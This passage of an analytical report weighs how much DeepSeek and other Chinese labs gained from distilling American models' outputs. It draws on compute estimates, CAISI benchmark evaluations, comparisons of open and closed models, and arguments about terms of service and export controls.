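| Original pages only | 10²² | 1.061 | 6 |
| 32% rewritten pages | 10²² | 0.983 | 10 |
| The rewriter | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.972 | – |

The student nearly matched its teacher with a tenth of the computing, but the rewritten text explains only part of that saving. The teacher, which did the rewriting, has only 1.7 billion parameters and had trained on 11 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for such a small model. That made it easy to match with less computing, and the model trained only on original pages already beat the teacher on six collections.

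The gains in mathematics and programming were much larger. Training only on rewritten pages instead of only on originals lowered the score from 1.33 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 in programming. The rewriter had trained on better mathematical and programming text than the original pages contained, and some of what it learned carried over into its rewrites. If other companies' text did help DeepSeek in pre-training, the benefit would probably show in these subjects.

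A developer can get some of this benefit without a stronger teacher. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues used rewriters that were the same size as the students and trained on the same five billion tokens of web text, plus only a thousand examples from a stronger model. The students still beat the best models trained on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Earlier work they cite found little further gain from rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters.

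DeepSeek could therefore have done this kind of rewriting with its own models, and buying the text would have made little sense. Filling 32% of V3's pre-training with rewritten text would take 4.7 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times the high estimate for DeepSeek's use of Claude. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, those tokens would cost about $71 million, nearly 13 times the cost of V3's whole training run. The experiments also used a fairly weak collection of web pages, and rewriting helped less on a stronger one.

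### Epoch's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate the saving for the large models in dispute by comparing released models. It asked whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing could keep up. Its first piece of evidence was DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH.

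Epoch described that experiment as logit distillation, but DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on text that R1 had written. The evidence is therefore more relevant to paying customers than Epoch suggested. But the students write much longer answers than their base models, so each use takes more computing, which offsets some of the saving.

The difference between GPQA and MATH is a warning against relying on any one test. A teacher can make a student very good at a narrow subject for almost nothing, but matching the teacher across many subjects is harder. Epoch had two weaker pieces of evidence for that broader goal:

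- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by their speed, and they do only slightly worse on many tests.

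One saves tokens and the other saves parameters, so neither converts neatly into training compute.

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows another rough check. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues described as designed for distillation from GPT, scored 130.8 after about 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came out the same month and scored 126.9 after 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over seven times as much. The two models differ in many other ways and their error ranges overlap, so the comparison can't isolate the teacher's effect, but it is consistent with distillation reducing training compute several-fold.

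Epoch concluded that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing several times over without closing it. It called this a weak guess.

### Who gains more

A method helps a poorer laboratory catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps its rivals. If both sides become five times as efficient, a tenfold gap in computing remains.

Epoch thought the other ways of catching up were less promising under this condition. A poorer laboratory can invent better algorithms, but richer ones have more computing power to test their own ideas. It can also copy published or leaked ideas, but American companies can copy DeepSeek's too. Distillation favors the follower more because the follower can learn from a model better than any of its own.

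Leading companies can also benefit from distillation. According to Interconnects, they keep some models internal and use them to write training text. If distillation made a follower five times as efficient and a leader twice as efficient (both numbers are invented), the follower's relative gain would be 2.5-fold, and a tenfold gap between them would shrink to fourfold. The follower's relative gain may be even smaller if the leader's internal models are much better than those it sells.

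### R1 and o1

People suspected DeepSeek because of how R1 compared with OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including V3's pre-training. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Part of the gap is just the passage of time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and related each model's score $C$ to its training compute $F$:

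$$C = k\ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is how much more computing helps, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o. At a sixfold improvement per year, seven months are worth

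$$6^{7/12} \approx 2.8, \qquad\text{which leaves}\qquad \frac{10}{2.8} \approx 3.5.$$

This is an illustration, not a measurement of distillation, because the remaining factor of 3.5 combines any help from other companies' models, any DeepSeek engineering that was better than the general trend, and the error in the guess about o1.

Part of the unexplained factor of 3.5 reflects R1 being slightly less capable than o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.3 and o1 scored 142.3. The index uses a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' method, so the difference can be converted into computing. Judging by the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit on the original scale is worth about 24 points on the index. The three-point difference is then about 0.12 units, which at $k = 0.168$ corresponds to roughly twice the computing. Allowing for this cuts the unexplained factor to about 1.7.

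The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap in computing | Share explained by time | Left over | Left over after allowing for R1's lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: sixfold a year, seven months | 10 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Threefold a year | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Ninefold a year | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek's methods six months behind | 10 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
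| o1 took half the guessed computing | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| o1 took twice the guessed computing | 20 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

A result below 1 means R1 took more computing than the trend predicts, which leaves nothing for distillation to explain. Ho and colleagues estimated the ninefold rate for the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models. Their uncertainty range for the sixfold rate is much wider than the range in the table, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold a year, seven months of improvement would explain nearly the whole gap.

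The fourth row uses Epoch AI's guess from January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. If so, its methods were only about a month ahead of those used for GPT-4o, and most of the gap remains unexplained. Distillation could explain the rest, but so could a wrong guess about GPT-4o's training, which OpenAI has never disclosed.

The trend may already include some distillation. Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew had learned from a teacher, because the teacher's computing would distort the result, but they couldn't exclude models whose developers hadn't disclosed it. If half of the sixfold yearly improvement came from training on other models' text, better methods alone would account for only threefold a year, and the unexplained factor would rise to 5.3, or 2.5 with the allowance for R1's lower score. Attributing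 to distillation only the part of the gap that the full trend leaves unexplained would therefore understate its role.

Some evidence suggests that R1's efficiency wasn't extraordinary. In August 2025, seven months after R1's release, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index after an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That is nearly the same score as R1's, with slightly more computing. However, OpenAI had stronger models of its own to use as teachers, so this doesn't show that a developer could reach this score with similar computing and no teacher.

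### Savings outside the final run

These comparisons cover only the training of the released model. A teacher might save more computing in the experiments before it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | Spending | Share for final training runs | Other research spending per dollar of final training |
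| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of its spending should go to final training runs. That share is larger at MiniMax than at OpenAI, and Anthropic attributed far more exchanges with Claude to MiniMax than to DeepSeek. If copying explained the whole difference in shares between MiniMax and OpenAI, it would have cut MiniMax's total cost per dollar of final training by a little more than half.

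That reading is generous, because about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive, and a company can also save on experiments by reading its rivals' papers. DeepSeek hasn't published comparable accounts.

### What people in the field think

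Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, mainly because large-scale reinforcement learning requires the student model to generate its own attempts.

A teacher's examples can give that training a better start. A developer without a teacher can instead sample many answers from its own model and train on the correct ones, but this takes more computing. Much of the later work is building varied tasks and graders that the model can't exploit, and a rival's answers help less with that.

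Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks distillation mainly makes up for a shortage of data. American laboratories buy expert-written solutions and evaluations from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, including DeepSeek, and found no comparable industry in China. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work too poor to use. Independent companies such as DeepSeek are worse off than Alibaba or ByteDance, which can draw on data from their other businesses.

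If Xu is right, much of the saving can't be measured in FLOP. A thousand worked solutions from Claude may replace weeks of work by paid experts while barely changing the computing needed to train on them. The decomposition above would miss almost all of this saving, except where better data made the model more capable. DeepSeek would also be able to replace the teacher model by paying people to produce the data. Xu expects a complete cut-off from teacher models to be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

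Others give distillation a central role, including the American agencies, which called it the core of Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but says they have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and harvesting American models' outputs. The argument has some force, because if these companies have similar talent and far less computing, they must have some other advantage, and a stronger model to learn from is one of the few that only a follower has. But the argument combines the effects of chips and distillation, so it can't be used to estimate how much each contributed.

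The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which describe ways to avoid detection. It argues that the main benefit is gaining step-by-step reasoning, which it considers the most expensive capability to build. Its evidence shows that Chinese researchers value distillation and study it seriously. But DeepSeek put the cost of adding reasoning to V3 to make R1 at only $294,000, so the expensive part would have been finding out how to do it.

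Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a copier can skip some of the research and development on which OpenAI and Anthropic have spent an estimated $18 billion in computing since 2024. They also argue that the benefit compounds, because a better programming agent can write training data, build infrastructure and run experiments. A laboratory that improves its agent by distillation may then improve its next model faster, and an estimate of the computing saved on one model would not include that gain. Wildeford and Bearman concede, however, that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

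A lasting cut-off from other companies' models would help to decide between these views. DeepSeek should fall steadily further behind if distillation is central, but recover once it finds other data if Xu is right. No such cut-off has happened yet. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards, Chinese laboratories reportedly switched to GPT-6 Astra.

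## How far DeepSeek trails the American frontier

Nobody has yet seen how DeepSeek would do without access to other companies' models, but the gap between its models and theirs offers weaker evidence of how much it relies on distillation. If DeepSeek's ability came mainly from rivals' answers, its models should trail the models that produced those answers, especially on tasks the answers didn't cover. A developer with too few chips would also trail, so the tasks on which DeepSeek falls behind matter as well as the size of the gap.

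The most detailed measurement comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their questions are not public, so a model should not have trained on them. One, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

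The table gives scores in percent. The last column is GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by V4-Pro's. A model that solves 90% of tasks has odds of 9 to 1, and one that solves 96% has odds of 24 to 1.

| Benchmark | Domain | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | No | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 5.2 |
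| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | No | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 2.7 |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | – |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 1.0 |
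| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 4.1 |

V4-Pro is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA but 34 behind on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. Part of that contrast comes from GPQA's ceiling, since no model can score above 100. In odds, the gap on PortBench is less than twice the gap on GPQA. (The high ratio for SMT comes from about two problems out of 58.)

V4-Pro's worst result by this measure was on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges, though CAISI ran only some of them and estimated the rest. Even so, V4-Pro's weak scores don't correspond closely to which tests were kept secret. They come from long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, while its strong scores are mostly on exam questions.

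To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that 400 points mean tenfold odds. V4-Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460 points between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by

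$$10^{460/400} \approx 14.$$

If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. This ratio is larger than any in the table because each benchmark also includes tasks that both models almost always solve or almost always fail, which makes their overall scores more similar. V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

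### What the eight months depend on

Two weeks later, Brand and Lambert (2026) criticised this estimate in the Interconnects newsletter's *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, tracing the large gap to CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI does give these three of its nine tests half the total weight. It weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain, so CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 each carry a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth. Each mathematics test carries a fifteenth.

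Brand and Lambert also objected to CAISI's agent setup, a simple loop with a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate software, such as Claude Code. Better software would probably raise V4-Pro's scores, but it would raise the American models' too, so it's unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead. On Epoch AI's capability index, which also uses item response theory, they put the gap since R1 at roughly three to seven months.

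CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4-Pro did badly. It also ran V4-Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA score, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI noted, V4-Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But in *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimated from reasoning tests that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. In its internal tests of agentic work, the kind of work where CAISI found V4-Pro weakest, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which had been released five months earlier, in November 2025.

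CAISI also tested an early version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek updated the smaller V4-Flash on 31 July without changing its architecture, and its score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, rose from 40 to 50. That put it 6 points above the April version of V4-Pro, which has nearly four times as many active parameters. Some of V4-Pro's lag in April was probably due to unfinished post-training.

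### Cost at equal ability

CAISI also looked for an American model whose cost it could fairly compare with V4-Pro's. It excluded models that did much worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, with an ability of 749. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on tasks both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

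| Price per million tokens | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

This advantage was far smaller than the 27-fold gap in output prices between R1 and o1 in early 2025. It was still an improvement for DeepSeek, whose models had trailed American ones on both cost and performance in CAISI's first evaluation, in 2025.

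Epoch AI says OpenAI distills its "mini" models from larger ones. If that is true of GPT-5.4 mini, distillation produced a model with about the same ability and running cost as V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have done something similar with a rival's model, though the comparison doesn't show that it did.

DeepSeek's price advantage has since grown. Even after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, Artificial Analysis found that the July version of V4-Flash cost about 60% less per task, though it scored one point lower. Much of the difference came from DeepSeek's discount of about 98% on stored input, compared with 90% at most companies. V4.1-Flash is cheaper still for some work. Franzen calculated that having an agent reread 500,000 stored tokens 100 times would cost $0.15 off-peak, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's compact cache helps make its large discount on stored input possible.

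### The lag in autumn 2026

Newer measurements mostly cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. R1's lag at release was 130 days.

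Raschka gave no separate figure for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but it must have been at least 93 days behind on the same index, since K3.1 Pro led all open models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so American open models had a long lag too.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap at about four months on Epoch AI's index and 4.4 months on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for the best open model, GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek's open models must be at least that far behind on the same measure.

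All of these figures compare released models. Raschka pointed out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

### The claim about "select benchmarks"

In the April 2026 White House memorandum, Kratsios wrote that distilled models appear to match the originals only on "select benchmarks". He also warned that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' reliability, according to Axios.

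V4-Pro's scores fit the claim about benchmarks, and other open models show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by about 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how many months after a closed model first passed a given score an open model did the same. They got about the same result for Chinese models alone, going back to mid-2024.

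Several biases may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the models' scores. OpenAI funded the private benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed models on ARC's private puzzles sends the puzzles through the developers' own services, which creates some risk of leakage. CAISI avoided the hosting problem with V4-Pro, but it also used ARC-AGI-2.

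The contrast between public and private software tests also depends on which American model is compared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes V4-Pro and more American models.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Odds relative to V4-Pro, public | Odds relative to V4-Pro, held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
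| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| V4-Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much more on the held-out test than on the public one. But it trails Opus 4.8 by about the same amount on both, and slightly less on the held-out one. GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at PortBench. With only two software tests, it's hard to tell whether the larger gap reflects a weakness in Chinese models or a strength of OpenAI's.

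Even if the weakness on private tests is real, distillation is only one possible cause. A student model may do well on the kinds of tasks its teacher demonstrated and badly on others, as happened in the 2023 experiments with imitations of ChatGPT. A developer could produce the same pattern without a teacher by training a model on tasks that resemble public benchmarks or by failing to remove benchmark questions from the training data. *How far behind are open models?* favours this second explanation.

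A shortage of computing could also leave a model weak on hard, unfamiliar tasks. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, eight months of better methods have the same effect as about 3.3 times as much computing. A developer with the leaders' methods but less than a third of their computing would be about eight months behind if the leaders' computing had stayed constant. Their computing has probably grown, so the shortage would have to be larger to produce the same lag. DeepSeek shows some sign of being short of chips. Some experts blamed a lack of computing capacity for its nearly five-hour outage on 15 October, Riley reported, though capacity for serving customers isn't the same as capacity for training.

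Comparing V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini helps test all three explanations. GPT-5.4 mini scored within a point of V4-Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, 3 points lower on PortBench and the same on CTF-Archive. V4-Pro's uneven scores may therefore be typical of cheaper models rather than a sign that DeepSeek copied from a rival.

Some public tests show the same unevenness. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software vulnerabilities, by 84.5% to 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build a working attack. Both results came from Z.ai, which had an incentive to present its model well. The gap appeared on the harder task even though the test didn't rely on secret questions.

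### GLM-5.1 as a counterexample

A stronger version of the White House claim, that a distilled model is always inferior to its teacher, is probably false. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) responded to the memorandum a day later with results for GLM-5.1, which others had accused Z.ai of distilling from Opus 4.6. Lebovic used ten security scenarios built around unpublished vulnerabilities that his group had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model got full marks only if it found and exploited the vulnerabilities on its own.

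GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Opus 4.6 overall, and Alibaba had allegedly distilled Qwen 3.6 Plus from Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The previous large Qwen model had done badly on the test despite good public scores, so the test could identify a model that was good only at public benchmarks.

The test covered only ten scenarios in one field, and Lebovic acknowledged that they don't represent a model's full range of abilities. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM-5.1. Opus 4.6 could also have scored lower because it refused to attack some systems. CAISI, which disabled some of the American models' safeguards for its own tests, found the newer GLM-5.2 only about equal to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

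Whether a model performs better or worse than its supposed teacher is poor evidence of how its developer trained it. The example shows this even though nobody has proved that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6. If Z.ai did, its model beat the teacher at something difficult and unpublished, perhaps after further reinforcement learning. If it didn't, the accusers mistook an independently trained model for a copy.

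### Ability and the volume of outputs taken

If models got their ability mainly from rivals' outputs, the companies that took the most outputs should have the best models, other things being equal. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took the most, followed by Moonshot and then DeepSeek.

Moonshot's models rank first among the three labs, DeepSeek's second, and those of MiniMax, by far the heaviest reported user of Claude, third. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) placed V4-Pro second among open models at its release in April, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached third place among all models on Artificial Analysis' index in July. Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reported that DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash then placed ahead of MiniMax M3, a larger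 model.

This is weak evidence against a simple link between volume and ability. With only three companies, the rankings by volume and by ability would match by chance one time in six. They also differ in money, staff and chips, and Anthropic's count covers only the use of Claude that it detected. MiniMax might have been much further behind without Claude.

A fairer comparison would measure how much each company's models improved after it took the outputs. For Moonshot, the available baseline is CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which found the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified to DeepSeek's 54.8%, and both scored 40.0% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. NIST's list of publications includes no matching evaluation of MiniMax, and Anthropic hasn't published dated totals that would show which exchanges came before which model.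 The data are too thin to estimate how much a million exchanges improve a model.

Close observers disagree even about how much distillation contributed to a single model, Kimi K3. Interconnects argued that it played a relatively small part at most, and credited Moonshot with scaling up data, algorithms and training environments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called the model "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was six months behind the frontier overall, with its post-training closer than its pre-training. A laboratory that relied on a teacher model would show that imbalance, because teacher text helps most in post-training, but so would a laboratory without enough chips for a larger pre-training run.

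The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in hacking ability that the general index had not shown. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Moonshot's heavier reported use of Claude evidently hadn't given K3 the full range of American models' abilities.

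### V4.1-Flash before and after 17 October

DeepSeek reportedly used GPT-6 Astra for its October update. Comparing that update with the September version may be a better test, because they are two versions of one model, only five weeks apart. DeepSeek had credited the September version's gains to new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and that version came out too soon after Astra for distillation from Astra to have contributed much.

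The published change is small. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4.1-Flash went from 74.2% to 77% in DeepSeek's own testing, Riley reported. Claude Opus 5 scored 74%. Opus 5 still led on seven of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek published, including by almost 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Osawa called the improvements significant in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* and said they brought the model closer to the frontier.

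DeepSeek said it had tuned the update for agent software, including its own and two Tencent products. That tuning alone could account for a 2.8-point gain on a programming test. The company had improved V4-Flash by 10 points on Artificial Analysis' index in July, more than a month before OpenAI released Astra. The two scales aren't comparable, but DeepSeek could clearly make large improvements between versions without Astra. It may have used another model as a teacher.

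Held-out results would be more informative, but CAISI doesn't seem to have tested either version. NIST's list includes evaluations of V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 but none of V4.1-Flash. The public evidence is therefore too limited to tell whether Astra improved the model at all.

DeepSeek has released the weights of both versions, so CAISI could run them on PortBench under identical conditions. If the October version improved only on public tests, the most likely explanation would be tuning to benchmarks. If it also improved on PortBench, that would suggest a real gain in ability, which could have come from Astra or from more reinforcement learning. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the October version's answers had moved closer to Astra's than to those of other leading models.

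## Whether the advantage was unfair

OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek is free-riding combines four claims: that DeepSeek took the outputs of American models, that it trained its own models on them, that this made its models capable at a lower cost than it could otherwise have managed, and that taking the outputs was wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, since account records can't prove that DeepSeek trained on the outputs, and proof that it did wouldn't show how much it gained. Whether DeepSeek did wrong depends mainly on how it got the outputs and what it had agreed to, not on how useful the outputs were.

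The size of an advantage doesn't determine whether a developer gained it fairly. An engineer who uses a false identity to collect a thousand answers has deceived the provider, even if the engineer then deletes them. A developer can also gain a large advantage legitimately. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia largely distilled its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

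| Case | How the developer got the text | Likely gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude | Through fraudulent accounts, by Anthropic's account | Probably small |
| OpenAI-written answers in V3's pre-training | From public web pages | Unknown |
| Nvidia's Nemotron models | From Chinese open-weight models | Probably large |
| DeepSeek's small Qwen and Llama models | From DeepSeek's own R1 | Large |

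### Broken terms and undercut prices

The simplest complaint is that DeepSeek broke the rules of the services it used. Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all decided that the Chinese companies breached their terms of service by using the models to train direct competitors. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. If Anthropic's records are accurate, DeepSeek's staff deceived it, whether or not they gained anything.

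The rule against building competing models carries less moral weight than the deception. Lambert writes in Interconnects that providers have hardly enforced the rule, and he counts only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the Chinese ones. He objects instead to jailbreaking and false identities, and would call what the Chinese laboratories did abuse, not distillation. He has a stake in the question, since the Olmo models he worked on learned partly from closed models.

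A second complaint is that distillation lets rivals undercut the companies that paid for development. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that American companies spend billions on computing and try to recover the money by selling access. A rival that extracts the resulting abilities and gives them away lowers what customers will pay. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, fears that this is deliberate. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China could stay six to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend", then use the savings to overtake a weakened American industry.

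Unlike the complaint about terms, this one holds only if DeepSeek gained a lot from distillation. Harrigan's percentage describes a strategy he fears, not DeepSeek's costs. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign transfers. DeepSeek's low prices also owe much to its architecture, so it would have undercut American companies to some extent even without using their models.

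Kevin Xu reaches the opposite conclusion from Harrigan about the long run. Interconnects relays Xu's suggestion that Chinese companies that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

### The export-control argument

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to preserve its lead in computing. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines this policy, because a company that can't buy enough chips can still benefit from the computing American companies did on theirs. It says people who don't know about the distillation then credit the company's progress to innovation and conclude that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, which it considers another reason to restrict them.

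The argument is sound in principle, since a teacher's answers do carry some of the benefit of its training. But the point about needing chips hardly applies to the amount of text that Anthropic recorded for DeepSeek. By the six-operations rule, training V4-Pro once on 3.75 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (49\times10^{9}) \times (3.75\times10^{9}) \approx 1.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is about 900 chip-hours at V3's speed, or $1,800 at the usual $2 an hour. Chip restrictions can make it harder for DeepSeek to build a strong base model, or to run reinforcement learning on it, but they can't prevent fine-tuning on this scale.

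Anthropic warned that progress like DeepSeek's can look more home-grown than it is. That warning has little force for V3's efficiency, which outsiders can largely confirm. It has more force for V3's abilities, because outsiders can't see the training data. Toner warned against the opposite mistake, making policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft. She thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely.

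Smuggled chips may also help explain DeepSeek's capabilities. Just Security cites a senior American official who said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. If so, DeepSeek had a different improper advantage, and distillation explains less of what it achieved. The American government has also loosened its restrictions. In January, it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

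Anthropic benefits if Washington accepts its argument, because tighter restrictions would hold back its competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter restrictions again in July, citing distillation. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to be careful with its claims about how much DeepSeek gained. It is a weaker reason to doubt the account records, since Anthropic would risk its credibility with the government by inventing them.

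### China's reply and the defence of common practice

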